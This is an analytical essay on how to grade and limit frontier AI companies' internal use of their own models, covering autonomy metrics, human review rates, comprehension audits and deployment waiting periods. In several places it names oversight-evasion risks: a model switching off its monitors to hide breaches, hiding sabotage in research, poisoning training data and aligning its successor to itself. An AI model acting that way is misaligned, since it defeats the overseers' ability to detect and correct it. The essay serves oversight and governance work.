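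Charnock and colleagues would ask developers which uses of their internal models they prohibit. They give four examples of possible answers: autonomous deployment of code to production, unsupervised access to customer data, a model modifying its own weights, and access to GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train and run AI models). They don't recommend that every company ban these uses, but the list could be useful for defining the top of a scale. A company whose models do any of the four would get the highest grade for reach.

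The ban on autonomous deployment to production is the easiest to defend. It allows a model to write most of a company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, but not to deploy that code by itself. The customer data entry depends heavily on what "unsupervised" means. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk saying that Grok would read every post and watch every video on his platform, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. People can supervise such a system by checking samples and overall results, but they can't check each use of the data.

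The entry on weights is too narrow if read literally. A model that starts a training run for its successor doesn't modify its own weights, but its influence on the next model could matter just as much. The limit would be better if it covered the weights of any model the company plans to use or release.

Banning agents from GPU clusters has the opposite problem, because it would block much normal research. Agents need these chips to run machine learning experiments, and Anthropic evidently allowed at least one agent onto a sensitive cluster. Capping the computing power an agent can use without approval, and banning agents from the most sensitive clusters, would separate ordinary experiments from dangerous cases more accurately.

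The list also has no entry for changes to the company's own safeguards, although Stix and colleagues note that a model might be able to alter oversight mechanisms. Adding one may be the most important change, because a model that can switch off its monitors can hide a breach of any of the other four limits. The company's records would then wrongly support a lower grade.

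## Type of work and degree of autonomy

Permissions determine what a model could do inside a company, but what it does in practice depends on the work staff give it and how long it runs before anyone checks. An agent with access to a training cluster poses a modest risk if it draws graphs for one researcher, and a larger one if it plans and runs experiments over a weekend.

### Three types of use

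Stix and colleagues list their three types of internal use in order of increasing autonomy. They describe each type in general terms, so the examples here are only illustrations.

In light professional use, a model helps with a task that a person is still doing. A researcher might ask why a script keeps crashing and then fix it herself. In work support, the person hands over part of the work and uses the result, such as a dataset the model has cleaned for training. A virtual worker takes over a whole job and makes the decisions along the way. It might find out why a training method has become slower, test several fixes and adopt the best one. This category ranges from a single self-contained project to the replacement of entire teams.

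These types describe a single use of a model fairly well but are awkward for grading, because work support includes both output that a person checks and output that goes straight to another AI system. If one model cleans the data and another trains on it, each only supports the work, but together they do what a virtual worker would do, and nobody looks at the data in between.

The amount of delegation also doesn't show how much is at stake. An executive who asks a model whether to start a large training run, and follows its advice, is making light professional use of it, but that advice may matter more than a month of unsupervised work on the staff canteen's website. A grade therefore has to record what the work affects as well as how much of it the model does alone. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks is a reasonable starting point for recording what the work affects.

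The three types also lack numbers. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosure questions about three quantities that could supply some: how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and what share of internal inference (the computing used to run models, as opposed to training them) goes to internally deployed models.

### Length of unsteered runs

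An unsteered run is the time a model works between one human input and the next. To measure how long these runs last, a company needs timestamped records of every agent session and human message, and a rule that links sub-agents to the session that started them. Without that rule, someone who writes to a main agent every ten minutes would appear to be steering closely, even if twenty sub-agents had been working for hours.

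Charnock and colleagues ask only whether runs *generally* last seconds, minutes, hours or days, and a typical value can hide a few very long runs. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 runs in a day, of which 990 last one minute and ten last 20 hours. The typical run lasts a minute, but the ten long runs account for 200 of the 216.5 hours of agent work, or 92%. It would be better to publish the share of agent-hours in runs longer than, say, eight hours, along with the length of the longest run.

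A company can also shorten its runs on paper. If staff click "continue" every half hour without reading anything, no run exceeds 30 minutes.

Automatic monitors raise a different difficulty because they can interrupt an agent when no person does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), a real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or one in 47,000. A monitored run in which no human steps in is still unsteered, but it is safer than an unmonitored one. Companies should report monitoring separately and not count a blocked action as steering.

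An agent's running time is also easy to confuse with the time a person would need for the same task. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that over half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour bracket involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. An agent might finish the same task in forty minutes, or run for two days while it waits for experiments to end. The reported share is approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

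The intervention rate would fall if agents became more reliable, but it would also fall if researchers got busier and stopped looking, so a falling rate alone does not show that agents have become more reliable.

### Human review of changes

A training pipeline is the code, data and settings that produce a new model. The review rate is the share of changes to the pipeline in a given period that a human expert examined. Most of the data needed to calculate it already exists, because code repositories record who wrote and approved each change. Changes to datasets, prompts and reward settings (which determine the behaviour that training encourages) may be stored outside the repository, and a company that left them out would report too high a rate. The company would also have to decide who counts as an expert on each part of the pipeline.

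Even a 100% review rate can mean very little. An engineer who approves 120 changes in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If agents then triple their output and nobody joins the team, she has 80 seconds for each, and the review rate is still 100%.

Some evidence suggests this is happening. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. But staff at the companies describe something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

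Charnock and colleagues partly anticipate the problem by also asking which review methods a developer uses. This would distinguish line-by-line reading from a glance at an AI-written summary. A company could also report the median time per review and the number of lines per change, since agents can put a week's work into a single change, which is counted only once.

Review after the fact is much less extensive than review before a change takes effect. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's retrospective monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That could be adequate if the automatic sorting is good, but the ratio alone isn't enough to tell.

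Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so they propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research work and spends up to about ninety minutes questioning the team responsible for it. The team must explain the work's design, behaviour and results without help from AI, and at least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for non-public use.

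The audits rely on sampling. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, but if *f* is 5%, they give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Catching one failure also doesn't show how common failures are, so a small programme would be better at detecting that failures occur than at estimating their rate.

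Nobody has yet tried this at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the work of setting up access. That is little time for a company with thousands of employees. A more serious objection is that people may understand their work and still miss sabotage that a model has hidden in it.

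### Computing spent on internal models

Charnock and colleagues suggest measuring the share of internal inference by counting computing operations, chip-hours or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), averaged over the month before publication. Companies already track computing closely to control costs. Labeling each job correctly is harder, since the same model may write training code in one session and a birthday message in the next.

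This measure shows which models staff use but not how much they use them. If a company spends 10 units of computing on internal inference and internally deployed models account for 8 of them, it reports 80%. If staff then double their use of every model, the figure is still 80%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a broader breakdown that avoids this problem by dividing all of a company's computing among its activities, including training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. In the imaginary company, it would show internal inference rising from 10% of the total to 18%. The breakdown can still be misleading, because a more efficient model can do more work with less computing, and a surge in customer demand would lower the internal share even if staff had changed nothing.

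Restrictions on one model can also make the figures misleading. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its then unreleased model Astra to research environments with higher security, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. An outsider who saw only the Astra-class figure could wrongly conclude that research had slowed sharply.

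### Fourteen metrics for automated research

The breakdown of computing is one of fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap widens when delegation grows faster than reliability and checking. A longer unsteered run doesn't necessarily widen it, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision.

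Six of the metrics bear most directly on how a company uses its models:

| Metric | What the company would record | How it can mislead | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of time saved on each kind of task | People misjudge their own speed, and their expectations shift | High |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations | Low to moderate |
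| Researcher time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or reviewing AI | Fewer hours may involve more mental effort, or follow from new priorities | Moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, the kind of review it had, and when someone found the defect | Companies define defects and reviews differently, and some defects stay hidden | Low to moderate |
| Distribution of computing | Computing used for each activity | Efficiency and customer demand also change it | Moderate to high |
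| Permission lists | Which actions need human approval | Staff may grant exceptions easily or approve without looking | Moderate to high |

The other eight give context. Four of them test how well AI does research tasks, how it compares with people and with mixed teams, whether it misbehaves, and whether a company's oversight would catch a model told to sabotage research. Another tracks how much less computing a given level of performance needs each year. The remaining three cover incidents in which a model tried to subvert real work, the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, and the share of research spending that goes on computing.

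Retrospectives are the best way to check whether an 80-second review is enough. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated changes, note whether each had a quick glance or a detailed audit, and count the defects found later. If the changes that got a glance had no more defects than the others, quick reviews might be good enough. If defects kept appearing weeks afterwards, even a 100% review rate would not be reassuring. The method can't detect sabotage that nobody ever discovers, and current checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

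The survey on high-stakes decisions would cover executives who only ask AI for advice. It asks whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the forms that staff already complete for major approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run.

They acknowledge that most of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate it for fear of government intervention. Bodkin and colleagues add that a metric is of little use without an agreed value at which someone has to act, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one for the figures they publish.

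### What developers have disclosed

Early disclosures named the type of work but not the degree of autonomy. For example, OpenAI said it used Codex to debug Codex training. "Debug" could mean that the agent read logs and suggested a cause, which would be work support, or that it stopped the run, changed the code and restarted it, which would make it a virtual worker.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a sceptical reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The two organisations disagree partly about how much staff productivity must rise to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic thought it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, while Redwood Research guessed that making researchers' labour about five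 times faster would be enough. Benzinga reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast.

A productivity gain is poor evidence of autonomy. Someone may produce four times as much while still checking every line the model writes, and an agent that works alone all night may produce nothing useful.

The September figures are closer to what is needed for grading. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The ratio measures the volume of agent work well, but not the length of runs. The 3.1 workdays equal 24.8 hours, which could be one agent working around the clock or 25 agents working for about an hour each.

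OpenAI also reported how usage varied among its researchers, a group that includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Grading the company by its typical researcher would miss most of the delegation.

Anthropic tried to measure autonomy using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, while a human supervises, corrects and approves. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none of the measured work was fully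 autonomous.

According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. This is far more useful than a count of AI-written code, but a Claude model is grading Claude's own role, and the sample misses work that leaves no written trace. The overall percentage also doesn't distinguish between leading a literature search and leading the design of a training run.

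METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined the company's automation more closely. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Measuring autonomy is therefore difficult even with good access, and publishing the measurements can conflict with a company's commercial interests.

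### Drawing a line on the spectrum

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a limit on how far companies go with recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes RSI as a spectrum rather than something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end are mundane jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code that filters data or making calculations on chips more efficient. At the other end, a model builds its successor alone, the successor builds another, and no human intervenes or understands the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He says AI can't yet do it but may be able to soon.

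He wants a principled line somewhere in between, and suggests a waiting period during which a significantly more capable new model may not help to improve future models. This limits how soon a company may use a model for this work, and doesn't require judging how autonomous the model is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but thinks the proposed period is too short.

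A line based on autonomy would need a different test, and one candidate is human approval. A 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum for scientists, would let an AI system copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approved and helped (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues). But a company can meet this condition almost indefinitely. All the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic has human approval by definition, whether or not the approver understands it.

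The line could also be drawn at the top of Epoch AI's scale, so that a company would cross it once any task reached full autonomy. This would be too strict, because an agent that tidies log files every night without supervision would break the rule. It would also be too lax, because a company could run its entire research programme at AL4, with a person approving each step in seconds, and still comply.

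A third option is to grade access by who starts the work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and pushing towards the fourth. On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, and people steer by stating their intent and review only exceptions. This criterion is easy to check because logs can show whether a person or an agent started each run. However, a person can easily evade it by starting one agent that starts a thousand others.

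Some researchers doubt that any concrete line will work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway acceleration that people fear. The failures of these three tests partly support this view.

The most promising place to draw a line is around a few decisions, rather than in the middle of the spectrum of autonomy. OpenAI says that people still choose what its researchers work on, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling, pausing or deploying a system. A rule could require a named person to make each of those decisions and to explain it to an auditor without AI help. An auditor can check a short list of decisions, but not a billion agent actions a month.

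A serious weakness of this line is that it comes late. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate nearly all research while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. OpenAI's finding that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a decision to start a training run can take a single sentence. A grade would have to rise well before that point, as unsteered runs get longer and reviews get shorter, even if the only outright prohibition concerns the final decisions.

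## Duration of access and waiting periods

Two durations matter to internal access. Exposure is how long a model has been in use inside the company. A gate, such as Amodei's waiting period, is how long the company must wait before it may put the model to a particular use. Longer exposure usually means more risk, while a longer gate is supposed to reduce it, so the fact that a company has had a model for 60 days could be a reason for concern or the result of a precaution.

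### How long a model has been inside

GPT-4 is the usual historical example of exposure. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, and Stix and colleagues put the internal period at six months. OpenAI worked on the model's safety in that time, but it also said at the launch that its staff had been using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. The six months therefore included both testing and ordinary office work, and the total doesn't show how much of each.

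The end of the period is also uncertain. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot, which it had begun opening to the public five weeks earlier, already ran on the model. The period ended in February if it is measured to when an outsider could use GPT-4, or in March if it is measured to OpenAI's own release.

Mythos Preview spent about a quarter as long inside Anthropic before its announcement. This doesn't imply proportionally less risk, because the model was far more capable and was used in a company that relied much more on agents.

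Hours of agent work are a better measure of exposure to accidents and sabotage than calendar days. If ten researchers each run a model for one hour a day, it accumulates 2,000 agent-hours in 200 days. If 3,000 employees each run a different model for ten hours a day, it accumulates 420,000 agent-hours in two weeks, which is 210 times the exposure in 7% of the time. The rate also changes within one company. A day of access at OpenAI involved much more agent work in August 2026 than in May.

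Measuring access in calendar days suits the risk of theft, which doesn't depend on use. It is less useful for the risk of concentration of power, which depends on how far the internal model is ahead of what everyone else has. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between an internal model and the public one means a larger gap in ability. A six-month lead is much larger in 2026 than it was in 2022.

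### From a nine-month lag to a 14-day wait

The idea of basing access to a model on its age is a few months older than Amodei's essay. In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which lists options for pacing it within the United States. One option was to let companies use a model for AI research only after a wait of "perhaps 9 months" from the end of its training.

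They favored the rule because it would lengthen the time AI takes to go from automating research to far surpassing people. It would also postpone the point at which a model doing AI research is capable enough to sabotage that research and align the next model with itself.

Such a rule is now often called a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes it from a deployment freeze. Under a nine-month lag, a company doing research in January may use models from the previous April, and in February it may use models from May. Under a freeze, regulators choose a level of capability, and companies may not use any model above it for AI research, however old the model gets.

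In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei presents the wait as a limit on the speed of AI development. He opposes stopping or pausing development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are large.

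Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before any law requires one. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may grow.

Anthropic's 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei's defence is that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, but a one-day delay would do that too. The better argument for 14 days is that Anthropic will find out which jobs staff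 think the rule covers, and whether it can tell when someone breaks the rule, before any law depends on the answers. Lifland also values the experiment partly as practice.

In the same essay, Anthropic announced a second delay. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the weights better. Unlike the waiting period, which applies after a model exists, this delay postpones the model's creation.

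### What may continue during the wait

Amodei's rule bans only using the new model to improve future models. On a plain reading, Anthropic's staff could still spend the 14 days testing it, writing marketing copy with it or letting it answer customers' questions. The wait therefore does little about the danger that prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, since an agent doing permitted work could damage the company's infrastructure on the first day.

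Many jobs are also borderline cases under the ban. An engineer might ask the new model to fix a fault in a cluster that runs both customer services and training. A safety researcher might use it to study why models deceive people, and the findings could make the next model more capable as well as more honest. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks would include both jobs, but a company could reasonably argue that neither is aimed at making future models more capable.

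Auditors would have to judge what each piece of work was for. Lifland and colleagues recognise this problem in a different proposal, a legal limit on risk, which they say would require auditors to classify the interactions in which AI is automating AI research. In a company with thousands of employees, auditors would have to sort a very large number of sessions by purpose, probably using another AI model for most of them.

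A stricter rule would be much easier to check. The LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that during the wait a company may use a new model internally only for safety testing. The auditor then looks for any use outside the testing team and doesn't have to decide whether a bug fix counted as research. The company may keep training the model during the wait, because changing its weights doesn't count as using it.

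The stricter rule has greater drawbacks because staff cannot use the model for any of their ordinary work during the wait, and the company loses the chance to find faults that appear only in such work, as they did with OpenAI's model for long tasks. A company following annawang's rule would need testers who could imitate long, messy, everyday work, or it would find those faults only after the wait ended.

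A lag can apply only inside the company, or it can also cover use by outsiders, which elifland and romeo call a "uniform" lag. If a developer released a new model to the public during an internal-only lag, a rival could use it for AI research while the developer could not. A uniform lag would apply to the rival too, but someone would then have to detect AI research among the developer's customers.

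### When the clock starts

A 14-day wait is exact only if its first day is defined. A model isn't created on a single date, and staff may be using some of its checkpoints before training ends, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6.

annawang lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final checkpoint, or any checkpoint similar enough to represent the model that the company eventually uses. The choice can matter more than the length of the wait. Suppose late-stage training takes eight weeks and the wait is 14 days. If the clock starts at the first checkpoint, it runs out six weeks before training ends, and the finished model faces no wait at all. Starting at the final checkpoint avoids this, but every later correction produces a new final checkpoint. A company that discovered a flaw on day 13 would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its date.

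Using a representative checkpoint is more sensible in principle, but the company would argue that an early version was representative, and an outsider would need detailed test results to dispute that.

Constantin describes Anthropic's 14-day period as starting when training ends. As worded, the rule would not cover snapshots that staff receive before then. It could hold back a finished model for two weeks while agents built on the previous week's nearly finished version were already working on its successor.

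The most workable answer is to give each checkpoint its own waiting period. Under annawang's proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which model the developer is running without holding a copy. The waiting period starts when the auditor receives the hash. If the wait is 14 days and the auditor receives hashes on days 0, 7 and 14, staff can start using those checkpoints on days 14, 21 and 28. A new checkpoint doesn't restart the wait for an old one, and staff can keep using an earlier version while a corrected one waits its own 14 days.

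A hash proves that the company had the weights by a certain date, but not that nobody used them earlier. To show that, the auditor needs records of what ran on the company's machines and a way to check that the records are complete.

The rule must also define which models are new enough to need a wait. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" seems to exempt small improvements, which can add up. If a law applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the one before, on some agreed scale, a company could improve its model by 8% five times in a row and end up with a model 47% more capable without ever waiting. annawang's version avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The second 8% step would then trigger the rule, because the two together come to nearly 17%. Once any checkpoint in a family of models crosses the threshold, the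 rule covers the whole family, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. A minimum level of capability would exempt models that nobody is worried about.

annawang would begin with a wait of 10 days and possibly raise it to 90. The reason for raising it is that more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time, or when a model keeps a memory between tasks. There is an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a version that could counter it, the auditor may release that one checkpoint early for that one purpose, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

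A stricter rule would forbid the developer to train the next checkpoint until the current one's waiting period ends. annawang rejects this for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each submission would halt their training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the halt, so the next training run could produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

### How much time a wait would buy

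Two groups have estimated the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI progress might speed up once AI does the research. Lifland reports results for the point when AI matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research, and for the later point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports the delay to superintelligence, a still later milestone.

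| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | About 4 weeks (Lifland) | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months (Lifland) | About 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |

The figures are consistent with each other, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions. They also assume, generously by Lifland's own account, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in place throughout the takeoff. If companies could exempt small improvements, as Amodei's wording seems to allow, the delays would be shorter.

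Gould and Bostock explain that even a two-month wait has such a limited effect because research continues with the best model the company may already use. That model is only slightly behind the new one, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it.

A simplified calculation, which is not how the AI Futures Project's model works, shows the size of the effect. Let *L* be the length of the wait in days, and let *s* be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In *L* days the old model does work that the new one would have done in *L*/*s* days, so the time lost is

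*L* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets research back 20 days. If it makes research only 1.1 times as fast, the same wait sets it back five and a half days. A single wait can't cause a delay longer than itself, but delays add up over successive models, so a 60-day rule can produce a total delay of 126 days. By the same formula, waits have more effect later on, because the delay grows from a small fraction of the waiting time to most of it as each new model speeds up research more.

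This fits Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. The comparison is a little unfair to the waiting period, because Amodei lists pacing the frontier as a separate principle for legislation and would let an agency extend the wait. But the initial 60 to 90 days do fall well short of a year.

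In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of about six months. The true figure is probably higher, since a 14-day wait produces about 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that the return falls as the wait gets longer. This is a crude estimate from two points, but it suggests that the nine-month lag proposed in August was closer to the right size for Amodei's goal than 90 days is.

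Limits on computing power might achieve more than lags, and sooner. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of runaway progress, by a year. They think this would most likely still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. In their comparison, elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better. They recommend both if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long term.

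The delay that Anthropic emphasized most has the smallest effect in the modelling. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that may be a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues, and its results are ready for the training run when it starts. By the same measure, a 14-day wait has a much larger effect, provided that Anthropic keeps to it for years of increasingly fast progress.

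These estimates leave out what a company might learn during the wait. A two-week wait is 14 times as long as Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, and finding a serious fault in that time could matter more than a month's delay. But a fixed wait ends on schedule regardless of what the tests have found. The power to stop a deployment would have to come from Amodei's other proposals, under which companies would assess the risks whenever they begin using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block a deployment that put the public at unacceptable risk.

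### Releasing the model first

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during that period. Under this amendment, no company in the industry could use a model to build its successor until that model had been available to ordinary users for at least 90 days. Patel argues that the rule would help developers improve alignment through experience, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, stop power from concentrating in the leading company and make the race less intense.

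The amendment responds to companies' incentives not to release their best models. Releasing a model requires safety classifiers, interfaces, legal checks, arrangements with cloud companies and extra training in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. A company racing to automate its research gains little from that work. It may also fear that each release will provoke a political reaction by threatening another group of jobs. Patel therefore expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to their best models unless they are forced to.

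The rule would let a company take as long as it needed to prepare a release and keep its filters. Patel would accept a public version that refuses to do advanced machine learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models during the 90 days. Under the rule, for example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only after Fable, the version with safeguards, had been available to the public.

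One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release, as many of the employees in Mills's report believe. Patel replies that such a model is even less fit to build its successor, and compares keeping it for internal use to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. On this view, the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with AI research. For example, a company whose monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon can't trust them to catch a group of agents poisoning training data.

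This is persuasive for models that might act against their developers' wishes, but much less so for misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few hundred screened researchers but disastrous if even one of hundreds of millions of users were determined to misuse it. Catching that user is also a different task from catching a disloyal agent, and a company might be good at only one of them. The difference matters now because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic also couldn't use those models to build better ones during the pause. Patel would presumably welcome this, but the 90-day wait would then have no fixed end.

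The concessions that make the amendment safer also make it less effective. If the public version refuses to do machine learning research, 90 days of public use will reveal very little about how the model behaves when it does that research, which is the use the rule is meant to control. Customers would find many other faults and learn roughly how capable the model is, but they would not see thousands of agents working for days on a training cluster.

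If a company can use a model for research only after releasing it publicly, it has a strong reason to release early, which puts pressure on it to rush the safeguards that Patel wants it to take time over. More capable public models would also help competitors abroad. Lifland and colleagues argue that one advantage of slowing down US companies is that Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill, meaning to train their own models on the outputs. A public model that refused to do machine learning research could still be distilled, since a competitor can learn from its answers on any subject.

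## How testing by staff turns into everyday use

Under rules such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, a company can test a new model but must wait before using it for certain kinds of work. These rules depend on someone who can tell testing from use. Staff often move gradually from one to the other, and may still call their work testing long after they have come to depend on the model.

### From scripted tests to daily reliance

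No company has published a standard sequence of steps, so this one is only an illustration.

| Step | Purpose | Users | Tools | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted evaluation | Measure what the model can do | A few evaluators | None, or an isolated test machine | Every task, answer and score |
| Open-ended trial | Find surprises and judge how useful the model is | Individual researchers | Whatever each researcher connects | Chat logs, plus any notes the researcher makes |
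| Dogfooding | Find a product's faults in real work | Product teams, then other volunteers | The company's code, documents and messages | Usage figures and bug reports |
| Reliance | Get the work done | Anyone the model helps, and other programs | Everything the job needs | Ordinary work records, which may not name the model |

In a scripted evaluation, a program sends the model a fixed list of tasks and scores the answers, which are useful only as evidence about the model. In an open-ended trial, a researcher gives the model problems that weren't written as tests, and her own work is the easiest source of good ones. She might ask it to speed up a slow script she has been meaning to fix. If it succeeds, she has learned something about the model and also has a faster script, which she has no reason to throw away.

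Dogfooding means that staff use their own company's unreleased product in daily work, partly to find its faults. A product team might put the new model behind the company's internal coding assistant and ask colleagues to report problems. The assistant has to work on real code to run into the faults that appear there. The records also get worse at this step, because the team no longer has a score for every answer and mostly hears about failures that annoyed someone, rather than mistakes that nobody noticed.

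Reliance begins when people stop deciding each time whether to use the model. This happens when a team drops its older tool, a nightly job calls the model automatically, or a manager sets a deadline assuming that staff will use the model.

None of this needs a formal decision, because different people make the changes for sensible reasons. The researcher keeps her script, an administrator gives access to a team that asked for it, and an engineer sets the coding assistant to use the newest model by default. Use can also grow too slowly to attract attention. Suppose a pilot group of 20 people grows by 20% a week. After twelve weeks it has about 178 members, but it has never added more than 30 in a week.

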